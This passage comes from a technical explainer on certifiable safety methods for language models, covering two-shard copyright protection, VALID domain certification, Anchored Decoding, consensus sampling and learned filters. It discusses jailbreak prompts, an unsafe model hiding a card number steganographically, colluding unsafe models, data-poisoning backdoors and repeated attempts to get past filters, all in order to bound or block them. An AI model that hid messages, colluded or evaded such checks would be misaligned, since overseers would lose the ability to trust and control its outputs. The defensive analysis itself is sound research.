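Training a separate safe model for each of millions of works is out of the question. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two parts, or shards, so that each copyrighted work is in only one of them, and train a model on each. Whatever the work, one of the two models has never seen it. Call the models q₁ and q₂. The combined model is

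p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the minimum over all texts, so that the probabilities add up to one. The minimum is never larger than q₁ or q₂, so p is at most 1/Z times either of them. It is therefore within log₂(1/Z) bits of both models, including the one that never saw the work.

Suppose that each model has memorised a different poem and recites it half the time, and that otherwise they write the same ordinary text. Each poem has practically no chance of appearing under the other model, so taking the minimum removes both poems, and p writes only the ordinary text. Here Z = 1/2, so no text is more than twice as likely under p as under q₁ or q₂.

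The quality of the bound depends on Z, which measures how much the two models overlap. For any two numbers a and b, the smaller is (a + b − |a − b|)/2. Adding this up over all texts gives

Z = 1 − TV(q₁, q₂)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If they overlap by half, a text can be at most twice as likely under p as under the safe model. With an overlap of 1%, the factor is 100, and with an overlap of one in a million it is a million. If they don't overlap at all, Z is zero and the combined model doesn't exist. In that case no other model could be within a finite max divergence of both.

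Nobody can add up the minimum over all long texts, so in their language experiment Vyas and colleagues combined the two models one token at a time. The bits for each token add up over the text. They trained pairs of models, with up to 350 million parameters each, on separate parts of a web corpus. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original. On average, the bits per token came to 7% of the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If this average held throughout, a passage with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ under the safe model would have a probability of at most about 2⁻⁵⁵⁸ under the combined one.

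But the average comes from ordinary text, and the two models disagree most on passages that only one of them has memorised. Suppose q₁ has memorised a novel and gives its next word 99%, while q₂ gives that word 10%. The minimum is 10% for the memorised word and at most 1% for all other words together. After rescaling, the combined model gives the memorised word at least 91%, which is close to q₁'s probability. In log probability, it is more than three bits above q₂'s for a single word.

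A second algorithm uses rejection sampling instead of the token-by-token minimum. It draws a complete output from a model trained on all the data, and releases it only if that model makes it at most 2ᵏ times as likely as each shard's model does. If a fraction ν of the outputs pass, the released ones are within k + log₂(1/ν) bits of the safe model. Vyas and colleagues tried this on small images. They added copies of two images to a standard dataset until the copies made up about 2% of it, with each image's copies in a different shard. With k = 500, the algorithm rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 released images was a copy.

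Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce any particular image, pixel for pixel, with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. Multiplying this by 2⁵⁰¹ still gives a bound far below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. This covers only exact copies, and there are vastly more images that merely look like the original.

The construction fails if a work is in both shards, since neither model is then safe. If a work occurs in at most m documents, m + 1 shards are enough to leave one without it, though each model then has less data. For a much-quoted speech, m could be in the thousands. And for other kinds of unacceptable output, separation is impossible. Both halves of the web are full of insults, so if both models produce the same insult 3% of the time, the combined model will produce it at least that often. (Consensus sampling, a later method, also relies on agreement between models but allows for some of them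 being unsafe.)

### VALID: keeping a chatbot on its topic

A company that runs a medical chatbot can get a safe model more easily, by training one on medical text alone. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop users from getting such a chatbot to help with something else, even with a jailbreak.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. L is a capable general model that writes the answers. G, the guide model, is much smaller and trains from scratch on text about the permitted topic. For a prompt x, the system works as follows:

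1. L writes an answer y. Let N be its length in tokens.
2. If L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), the system releases the answer.
3. If not, L tries again, up to T times in all. If every attempt fails, the system abstains.

The threshold grows with the length of the answer because G is a weaker model than L. Even on medical questions, G gives each token a lower probability than L does, and these gaps add up, so a fixed threshold would reject nearly all long answers.

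Write M(y | x) for the probability that the whole system releases y. The certificate is

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y), for every prompt x

The proof has two cases. If y fails the test, the system never releases it in response to prompt x. If y passes, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and L has at most T attempts to produce y, so the system releases it with probability at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

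The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side because G doesn't take it as input, so a jailbreak can't get past the bound. Take two answers of 20 tokens each, one about medicine and one about tax fraud, with k = 5 and T = 4. Suppose an attacker has found a prompt that makes L very likely to write the tax fraud answer.

| | Medical answer | Tax fraud answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under G | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 2⁻¹⁸⁰ |
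| Probability under L | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Ratio of L to G | 2⁵⁰ | 2¹⁶⁰ |
| Highest ratio allowed | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Result | Released | Rejected |
| Certificate | 2²², so no limit | 2⁻⁷⁸ |

If an attacker's prompt makes L likely to write the tax answer, it also raises the ratio, so the test rejects the answer. The answer can pass only if L's probability of writing it is at most 2⁻⁸⁰. Four attempts then produce it with a probability of at most 2⁻⁷⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, and this bound is the certificate. For the medical answer, the certificate is above one, so it places no limit on that answer, as the company wants.

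### How tight the certificates are

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three topics. For Shakespeare's plays and computer science news, L was a fine-tuned model with about 2 billion parameters, and the guides had 34 million and 109 million. The off-topic texts included film reviews and an old translation of the Bible, chosen because its language resembles Shakespeare's. For medical questions, L was Llama-3-8B, and the guide had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 questions and answers based on medical research papers. The off-topic texts were questions and answers on other subjects, such as geography.

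They set k so that the system would wrongly reject 10% of on-topic texts. On all three topics, 95% of the off-topic texts then had a certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. The median off-topic medical text had a certificate about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that L gave it after an ordinary prompt. L is presumably more likely to write the text after a hostile prompt, so the real improvement may be larger.

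A company might instead start with the bound it needs and check how useful the system remains. On a standard medical test, L alone scored 73.4%. Emde and colleagues then counted a question as correct only if L chose the right option and the system would also release the full correct answer. With a certificate of 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic text in the test set, the score fell to 66.7%, and at 10⁻¹⁰ it fell to 47.7%. Losing seven points seems acceptable for a chatbot that has to stay on topic, but losing 26 would be hard to justify. These results allow only one attempt per question. More attempts would help, since the bound grows in proportion to T, while a larger T can greatly increase the chance that some answer passes.

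The guide would do badly as a chatbot on its own. It only has to tell medical text from other text, which takes little medical knowledge. The same weakness means VALID can't tell good medical advice from bad. A small model can hardly distinguish "Take this with alcohol" from "Never take this with alcohol". Emde and colleagues accept that their method can keep a model from discussing other topics but probably can't align it.

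Because the guide ignores the prompt, it can also approve an answer to an off-topic question. A tax chatbot may reply "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The same reply would probably also pass if someone asked how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the word "shower" would show that the reply is off topic.

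### A bound on each text doesn't bound them all together

The certificate limits the probability of each individual text, but a company cares about the total probability of all forbidden texts, and there are very many of them. In the example, each off-topic answer has a probability of at most 2⁻⁷⁸. But if there were 15 possible tokens at each of the 20 positions, there would be more than 2⁷⁸ different answers. Their bounds would add up to more than one, so they would not limit the total probability of an off-topic answer.

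The certificate, summed over all forbidden texts of length N, is at most 2^(kN) × T × G(U), where G(U) is the guide's total probability for those texts. With k = 5, N = 20 and T = 4, this is below one only if the guide gives all forbidden 20-token texts together a probability of less than 2⁻¹⁰². A small neural network is unlikely to assign them so low a probability. The original inequality of Vyas and colleagues does bound the total, but it is just as weak when the permitted ratio is this large.

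Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute a useful total over all forbidden texts, because they can't list the texts or even describe the set precisely. They therefore define a domain certificate as the highest bound on any one forbidden text, and estimate it from a finite test set. In their example, a service handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, and they recommend a certificate of about 10⁻⁹. That service handles about 315 million requests a year, so on average the certificate limits any one text to less than one appearance a year, but allows up to 315 appearances from a set of a thousand texts.

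A certificate for single texts is still useful when the danger is a specific text, such as a password or a known recipe for a poison. It is much less informative about a topic such as tax fraud, because a vast number of different wordings could give someone the help they want.

### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) intervenes at each token, whereas VALID discards whole answers. The problem is again copyright. The risky model is an ordinary open model that has probably memorised parts of some novels, and the safe model was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text.

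Write q for the safe model's distribution over the next token and r for the risky model's. At each step, the method looks for the distribution that is closest to r, provided that its KL divergence from q stays within a budget. The solution is a geometric mixture,

p ∝ q^w × r^(1−w)

with a weight w between 0 and 1 that a quick numerical search finds at each step. If r is already within the budget, w is zero and the risky model writes the token alone. With no budget left, w is one and the safe model writes it. Suppose only two words could come next, and the risky model gives 99% to the one in the novel while the safe model gives it 1%. Equal weights give each word 50%. This mixture has a KL divergence of 2.3 bits from the safe model, compared with 6.5 for the risky model.

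The KL divergence of a complete text from the safe model is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. So if the divergences at each token never add up to more than K, the whole text stays within K of the safe model. The simplest policy would limit every token to the same divergence k, with K equal to k times the maximum length. He et al. improve on this policy in two ways.

One improvement, budget banking, lets the method save unused budget for later tokens. The two models often agree, for instance on the second half of a common phrase, and such tokens use almost none of the budget. If k is 1 and the first nine tokens have used 0.1 each, the tenth may use up to 9.1. This is risky because He and colleagues also found that large disagreements between the two models are a sign of memorised text, so banking makes more budget available where copying is most likely. However, a long memorised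 passage contains many such disagreements in a row and would presumably soon use up the saved budget.

The other improvement, prefix debt, accounts for the prompt. The opening of a famous novel is far more likely to trigger copying than a request for a biography, and the copying tends to begin early in the answer. The method compares how well the two models predict each token of the prompt, averages the five largest log ratios in favour of the risky model, and subtracts the result from the budget before the answer's first token. With a debt of 6 and k = 1, the safe model writes the first six tokens alone. Removing either improvement made the results worse.

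He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They measured copying in six ways, such as the longest run of words shared with the original. Anchored Decoding closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one, while keeping nearly all of the risky model's fluency and factual accuracy. A standing instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text hardly reduced copying.

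One test paired a risky model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, with a safe one, TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion and was trained by the team for the purpose. Among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap, the best produced text with 53% of its factual claims supported and a fluency score of 4.0 out of 5. TinyComma alone scored 9% and 3.0, and the best competing method scored 44% and 3.8. Generation took only 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone, because TinyComma is so small. The method normally needs two models with the same set of tokens, but a second version works byte by byte and can combine models with different sets.

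### Why the choice of divergence matters

These results are good evidence that Anchored Decoding reduces copying. Its formal guarantee is much weaker than it looks, because the main version limits the KL divergence instead of the max divergence.

Go back to the safe model that gives U a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A max divergence of 10 bits limits U to 2⁻⁹⁰. To see what a KL divergence of 10 bits allows, sort all texts into two groups, those in U and those outside it. Merging outputs into groups can't increase the KL divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. With a = p(U) and b = q(U), a budget of K therefore implies

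K ≥ a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

Expanding the logarithms gives a log₂(1/b), plus a term for 1 − b that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability a. That entropy is at most one bit. So K ≥ a log₂(1/b) − 1, and rearranging gives

p(U) ≤ (K + 1) / log₂(1/q(U))

With K = 10 and q(U) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is 11/100, or 11%. This is nearly the best possible bound, because a model that produces a text from U 10% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the safe model has a KL divergence of about 9.5 bits, which is within the budget. The same number of bits can therefore allow a probability of 10⁻²⁷ or one in ten. KL penalties in training have the same weakness.

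Vyas and colleagues knew this. For KL divergence, they proved a bound like the stronger one only under the condition that the log ratio between the two models is nearly the same for almost all outputs. The model in the example breaks this condition, since its log ratio is about 97 bits for the texts in U and slightly below zero for the rest.

He and colleagues tried values of k from 0.1 to 20 per token on texts of up to 200 tokens, so K for the longest texts ranged from 20 to 4,000. With k = 1 bit, K for a 200-token text is 200 bits. If the safe model would write a particular 200-token passage with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, the KL guarantee allows their method to write it with probability up to 201/600, or about a third. The same budget for max divergence lowers that limit to 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. They also tested a version of their method that uses max divergence. It balanced copying and fluency better but was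 less accurate about facts, and they recommend it as a serious alternative. A developer who wants a guarantee for rare outputs should probably choose this version.

Even a bound on max divergence gives little protection against short texts. If the safe model produces some insult once in a million answers, or with probability about 2⁻²⁰, a bound of 20 bits allows the system to produce it every time. These methods suit copyright because a long passage is so improbable under the safe model that even a bound of hundreds of bits is meaningful, but many other unacceptable outputs are only a few words long.

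The divergence is also hard to check from outside. In *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) point out that an exact calculation would have to cover every possible text, and propose estimating the KL divergence by sampling texts from the model and averaging the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. This is sensible for comparing systems, but a thousand samples will almost certainly miss an output that occurs once in a million. The average therefore can't prove a bound, and the largest ratio in the sample may be smaller than the largest ratio overall.

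### Copying from a model that meets the definition

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026), Aloni Cohen proves that models can satisfy near access-freeness and still let people copy training data word for word. Both of his constructions use max divergence, so a stricter divergence would not prevent this copying. (This Cohen had no part in the work on imitating a trusted person.)

The first is against the method that combines two shards. Suppose each model is trained to store works under descriptions of their ideas and to return a work when a prompt matches its description. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a user could innocently type something like "advice in rhyme about going out into the world" and get a whole Dr Seuss book. One model, q₁, has the book in its shard and returns it with certainty. The other, q₂, was trained without it and gives it a tiny probability, say 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The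 minimum of the two probabilities is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ for the book and zero for everything else, so rescaling raises the book's probability to one.

The bound is log₂(1/Z), which is 500 bits for this prompt, so the copying does not violate it. The combined model has no fixed k. Its protection depends on the prompt, and can vanish on exactly the prompts that bring out memorised text. The 91% in the earlier example was a milder case of the same effect.

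The second construction works for any fixed k, however small, but needs many prompts. The safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, which reveals nothing about any book. A near access-free model with k = 0.1 can raise the chance of heads or tails to about 53.6%. Which side it favours can depend on one binary digit of the training data, with a different prompt for each digit. A user who asked for the same digit several thousand times and took the majority answer would almost certainly get it right. Cohen proves that a user can recover the entire dataset this way with probability above 99%, even though every answer is within the limit, because the limit applies to each answer separately. The number of prompts is large, but it grows only polynomially with the length of the data and with 1/k.

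Both constructions are contrived, since no developer would deliberately build a model that leaks. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may work well in many natural settings, but objects that the definition doesn't guarantee what people want from it. He also cites some evidence from real image models. An attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2024) reliably drew infringing images from a system based on the rejection method of Vyas and colleagues. The result isn't conclusive, because the system's implementation differed from the original method.

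Cohen's repair is named after clean-room engineering, a way to copy the function of a competitor's product legally. A company gives a team a description of what the product does but doesn't let them see the product itself. Cohen compares what a user produces with the real model to what the same user would have produced with a model trained without the copyrighted work. A user is β-blameless if their chance of copying in this imaginary clean room is at most β. Training offers clean-room protection if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model. The comparison covers everything the user does, including asking thousands of questions and editing the answers.

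One way to achieve this is differential privacy, a method of training with added random noise. It ensures that removing any single item from the dataset changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The guarantee applies to the model itself, so it survives any number of prompts. The dataset must also be "golden", which means that at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. It could contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. If N is the number of copyrighted works that the data draw on, Cohen proves that the risk is at most

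κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, keeping the risk to 10% requires a β of about 3 in a billion, which is demanding. (The paper's own figure is one in a million, which seems to leave out the factor e^ε.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion, but no one can measure a user's β, including the user. With 10,000 works and a β of one in a billion, the risk falls to about 0.15%. Cohen considers the approach realistic for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items and hopeless for pretraining.

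### The reference model's own data must be clean

All these bounds depend on the probability that a safe model gives to the unacceptable text, so the developer can ignore the larger model's training data only if they take responsibility for the safe model's training data.

Cohen objects to the suggestion by Vyas and colleagues that a carefully licensed dataset would produce a safe model. An openly licensed parody may contain passages from a novel whose author never gave permission, and a model trained on the parody can reproduce them. Chen and colleagues add that the internet is full of excerpts, quotations and fan fiction, so nobody can remove every trace of a well-known work. They also worry that a defendant could make the divergence look small by picking a different safe model for each prompt and each work. He and colleagues say that what their guarantee means in practice depends on a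 safe model that is truly free of copyrighted text.

The dependence can also return unnoticed. In the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues trained the guide on medical questions and answers, then fine-tuned it on L's answers to the same questions. The certificate still holds for that guide, but the guide's probabilities now depend partly on L, and through L on the web text that the method was supposed to make irrelevant. If L's medical answers often repeated some falsehood, the guide could learn to give it high probability.

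The developer has a smaller dataset to worry about, but how much smaller varies a great deal. The guide in VALID was trained on 200,000 medical questions and answers, which a team could conceivably read, while TinyComma was trained on 169.5 billion tokens, too many for any team to read.

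## Can several models be combined when some may be unsafe?

VALID and Anchored Decoding each require the developer to trust a particular model. A developer may instead have several models and believe most of them are safe, without knowing which ones. Engineers make a similar assumption when they design groups of servers to keep working when a few machines fail. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies this idea to generative models, building on the two-shard method of Vyas and colleagues.

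The main concern is harm that nobody can find by inspecting an output. Steganography, for example, hides a secret message in an ordinary-looking text or image, and some schemes are provably undetectable without the key. A security flaw planted in a long program can be just as hard to find. However, a model that hides a message tends to give its own output a much higher probability than other models do, so comparing the models' probabilities for that output can expose harm that inspection misses.

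### How consensus sampling works

Suppose there are k models, of which at least s are safe. For each prompt, consensus sampling works as follows:

1. The system picks one of the k models at random and draws a complete output y from it.
2. All k models calculate the probability they would give to y. The system divides the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k.
3. The system releases y with a probability equal to this ratio.
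4. If it doesn't release y, it starts again, and after R failed rounds it abstains.

In this example there are three models and s is 2. Model C is unsafe, but the system doesn't know that.

| | Ordinary answer | Answer with a hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under model A | 4% | 0.01% |
| Probability under model B | 2% | 0.03% |
| Probability under model C | 3% | 50% |
| Average of the two lowest | 2.5% | 0.02% |
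| Average of all three | 3% | 16.68% |
| Chance of release once drawn | 83% | 0.12% |

This limits risk because the chance that any round releases y is the average of the s lowest probabilities. That chance is the product of the chance of drawing y, which is the average of all k probabilities, and the chance of then releasing it, which is the ratio in step 2. In the example, a round releases the hidden message with a probability of 0.02%, although model C writes it half the time.

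Now add this up over every output in U. For each output, the average of the s lowest probabilities can't exceed the average over any fixed group of s models, including the s safest. A round therefore releases something in U with a probability no higher than the average risk of the s safest models, and R rounds can multiply that by at most R. Write p for the whole system and p₁, …, p_s for the s models least likely to produce something in U:

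p(U | x) ≤ R × [p₁(U | x) + … + p_s(U | x)] / s

If two of three models each give an unacceptable answer once in a million times and R is 10, the system gives one at most once in 100,000 times, even if the third model's answers are always unacceptable. Choosing one of the three models at random would give an unacceptable answer about a third of the time.

The system never uses U, so the bound holds for every possible U, including kinds of harm that nobody has defined. The bound also limits the total probability of everything in U, whereas VALID's certificate covers one text at a time. Because the bound holds for every prompt, an attacker must plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models to use it. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

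### How much a hidden message can carry

The same argument limits how much information unsafe models can leak through an answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that consensus sampling behaves exactly as if R outputs were drawn in advance from the safe models alone, and the unsafe models could only influence which of these the system releases, or whether it releases none. That leaves R + 1 possibilities, so the unsafe models can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 4 this is about 2.3 bits, while a 20-digit card number takes 67. The limit applies to each answer separately, so leaks can add up over many queries.

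### Overlap and abstention

The system is useful only if it often finds something to release. This depends on how far the safe models overlap. As in the two-shard method, the overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs y, of the lower of their two probabilities:

Δ = Σ min(p₁(y | x), p₂(y | x))

If each round releases an output with probability Z, the system abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. With three models, two of them safe, the second-lowest probability of any output is at least the lower of the two safe ones, whatever probability the unsafe model assigns. The average of the two lowest is at least half of that, so Z is at least Δ/2. If the overlap Δ is 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 and the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. This bound is 35% for R = 10 and about 1% for R = 44, but R = 44 lets the risk rise to 44 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues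 prove that no other method can improve on both the worst-case risk and the abstention rate.

The bound on abstention requires most of the models to be safe, but the bound on risk doesn't. If s is 1, a single unsafe model can make the system abstain every time by giving zero probability to every output the other models produce.

The bigger problem is length, because small differences in style multiply over a long text. Suppose two safe models repeatedly choose between two equally good phrasings, and one model picks the first phrasing 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% for a single choice, about 4% for 100 independent choices, and less than two in ten billion for 1,000. With an unsafe third model, the system could then need about eight billion rounds for an even chance of answering, and the bound on risk would be weaker by the same factor.

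Real choices aren't independent. A model that starts with British spelling will probably continue with it, even if it was more likely to start with American spelling, so overlap may shrink more slowly than in this example. Still, Kalai and colleagues accept that harmless language models may overlap very little, and note that Vyas and colleagues found this even for models trained in the same way. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for short answers, such as chemical formulas or a yes or no. For longer answers, they suggest steering the models towards a common distribution, perhaps that of a small model that is unlikely to hide messages. The small model would then be a reference model, and the guarantee would again depend on its training data.

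### Testing consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments. One used strings of 64 binary digits instead of text. One safe source generated zeros and ones with equal probability, and the other generated ones 52% of the time. The unsafe source set some of the digits to a secret of 1 to 16 bits. Over 20,000 trials for each setting, consensus sampling suppressed longer secrets more strongly, and higher values of R led to less abstention. It had little effect on a one-bit secret, which a random string contains half the time anyway.

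The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images, and 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each image.

| Rounds allowed (R) | Abstained | Released an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, a true rate of 12% for hidden numbers would be consistent with these results. More importantly, both safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The unsafe source gave every ordinary image zero probability, which makes Z exactly one half and predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. The measured rates are close to these, given the sample size. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, and it couldn't have shown whether different models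 overlap enough.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test. They fine-tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify short requests by intent and to give medical advice. Three copies learned from good advice and one from bad advice. With s = 1 and R = 20, consensus sampling returned 326 of 360 classifications but only 2 of 80 medical answers. With s = 3, it returned all 360 classifications and 78 of the 80 medical answers, one of which was bad.

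The apparent success at s = 3, the correct number of safe models, goes far beyond what the theorem guarantees. The three well-behaved models themselves gave bad advice about 4% of the time, and multiplying this by R gives a bound of 83%, far above the measured rate. Consensus sampling was designed for harms that safe models almost never produce, which excludes ordinary bad advice.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

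Abstention is a serious drawback for a product meant to answer questions. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected drafts. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s drafts with the highest release ratios. For each shortlisted draft, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, then releases the draft with the largest total.

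Write μ for the average risk of the s safest models and ρ for the chance that a draft released in this last step is unacceptable. The bound on risk becomes

p(U | x) ≤ R × μ + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Cui and colleagues treat the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows, but it is only small if the overlap Z is large enough for the number of rounds R. With Z = 0.1 and R = 44, the last step is needed only 1% of the time. If Z is one in a billion, the system reaches that step almost every time, and the proof doesn't show that ρ is small. Kalai and colleagues had proved that a method that never abstains can't guarantee a risk below 1/Z times that of the safe models. This limit applies to Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always answers and so loses its guarantee when overlap is low.

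The last step could favour an unsafe model. With three models, s = 2 and only two rounds, both drafts make the shortlist, and the system releases the one with the highest probability under any single model. An unsafe model can therefore get its own draft released by assigning it a very high probability.

The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* simulated the unsafe models and counted an answer as safe if a safe model had produced it, whatever the answer contained. When fewer than half the models were unsafe, the share of prompts that got a safe answer rose from 20% with ordinary consensus sampling to 83% with the new method. But the share that got an answer from an unsafe model also rose from 8% to 17%, because ordinary consensus sampling had abstained on 72% of prompts. When the unsafe models colluded, that share rose from 16% to 32%. A company might accept this increase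 if it regards abstention as a failure, but probably shouldn't if it is worried about hidden security flaws.

### When the models share a fault

Both methods assume that at least s models are safe for the given prompt. Suppose there are five models, s is 3, and two of the models learned a false answer from the same bad source and give it 40% of the time. If the other three never give it, the three lowest probabilities are all zero and the system never releases the answer. If a third model learned it too, the three lowest are 0%, 0% and 40%. Their average is 13.3%, the average of all five is 24%, and the system releases the false answer 56% of the times it is drawn. The theorem still holds, but one of the three safest models is now unsafe.

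Poisoned web pages could make several models unsafe at once. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and if several developers collect the same pages, one set of poisoned documents might end up in the training data for all of their models.

Software engineers met a similar problem in the 1980s, when they tested an older proposal to have several teams write the same program independently and compare the results. In the Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986, described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), such programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way.

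Language models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more closely correlated errors, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, so this problem may be getting worse.

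Some of the evidence that models share faults is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so three models that sensibly gave every question a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any fault. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

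Agreement between models can still be useful when their errors are correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one study in which a majority vote among three programs written by AI agents cut average failures from about 387 to 131, and another in which mixing models gave less than half the benefit expected if their errors were independent. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), a poisoning attack on a small model succeeded 35.7% of the time. When 20 models trained on separate parts of the same data voted on each token, the attack's success rate fell to 1.5%.

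Models trained on different data are less likely to share faults, but they are also likely to overlap less and so abstain more. Narang and colleagues tried to ease this conflict by seeking agreement on each token instead of the whole text. Their most cautious rule changes the original model's score for a token only if every fine-tuned copy moves it in the same direction. They then trained a new model on the resulting text.

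When three of the four copies were trained on bad medical advice, this rule gave bad advice in 3 of 80 answers, compared with 34 for a single model trained on all the data together. The rule always produced an answer, but it has no bound like the one for consensus sampling, and it relies on the original model being safe wherever the copies disagree.

Narang and colleagues also tried a rule that requires support from only three of the four copies, so that one copy can't block something useful that it never learned. With one badly trained copy, this rule gave 1 bad answer out of 80. With two it gave 13, and with three, 36. They conclude that agreement measures support, not correctness, and warn that one supplier could pose as several to create that support.

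## Can a learned filter decide what reaches the reader?

AI companies often use a learned filter for questions that neither agreement between models nor exact rules can settle, such as whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. The filter is a classifier that scores how likely each text is to be unacceptable, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

### From a written policy to a filter

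A developer could train a filter by collecting real texts and paying people to label them. Rare harms may have few real examples, so some developers write a policy and have a language model generate examples from it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt filter built this way. Its developers fixed the policy, which they call a constitution, before generating any examples. For each subject, the policy describes what to block and what to allow, such as journalism, history and support for victims.

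The generated examples include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary. Without them, a filter might learn to block every mention of poison, including a parent's question about which houseplants are dangerous to a toddler. The filter's behaviour therefore depends on whoever wrote the policy and on the model that generated the examples, and any bias in the labels carries over to the filter.

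A filter can examine the prompt, the unfinished answer or the finished answer. A prompt filter can stop a request before the model does any work, but it has to predict what the answer would be. A filter for finished answers has more information, but the reader has to wait for the whole text. Chatbots usually display words as the model writes them, so a third kind of filter scores the answer after every token. It stops the model once the score crosses a threshold, but by then the reader has seen the beginning of the answer.

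### What error rates mean for a billion outputs

Suppose a model produces a billion outputs, of which 100,000 (1 in 10,000) are unacceptable. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the acceptable outputs would let 1,000 unacceptable outputs through and block about 5 million acceptable ones. Only about 2% of the blocked outputs would be unacceptable, because acceptable outputs are so much more common.

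A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more requests that have an acceptable answer, which is called over-refusal. The middle row of this table shows the filter just described, and the other two rows show what might happen if the developer moved its threshold.

| Threshold | Unacceptable outputs caught | Acceptable outputs blocked | Unacceptable outputs released | Acceptable outputs lost |
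|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 5% | 100 | 50 million |
| Medium | 99% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 million |
| High | 90% | 0.05% | 10,000 | 500,000 |

With the medium threshold, the filter makes the effect of bad training data a hundred times smaller but doesn't eliminate it. If worse data made the model produce unacceptable outputs ten times as often, the filter would release 10,000 of them instead of 1,000.

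An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds. Adding a second filter with the same error rate would cut the number of the 100,000 unacceptable outputs that get through from 1,000 to 10, provided its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. If both filters miss the same texts, the number stays at 1,000.

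### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The filters are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their constitution lists permitted and restricted subjects. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones.

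A language model without safety training wrote prompts and answers on both kinds of subject. The team multiplied these by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless text from contractors to reduce over-refusal.

One filter checks the prompt, and a second checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Each answer in its training data has a single label, which the filter learns to predict from every partial version of that answer. In use, the system stops the answer the first time a score exceeds the threshold, even if later words would have lowered the score. Towards the end of training, the filter therefore learns from its highest score so far instead of its current score.

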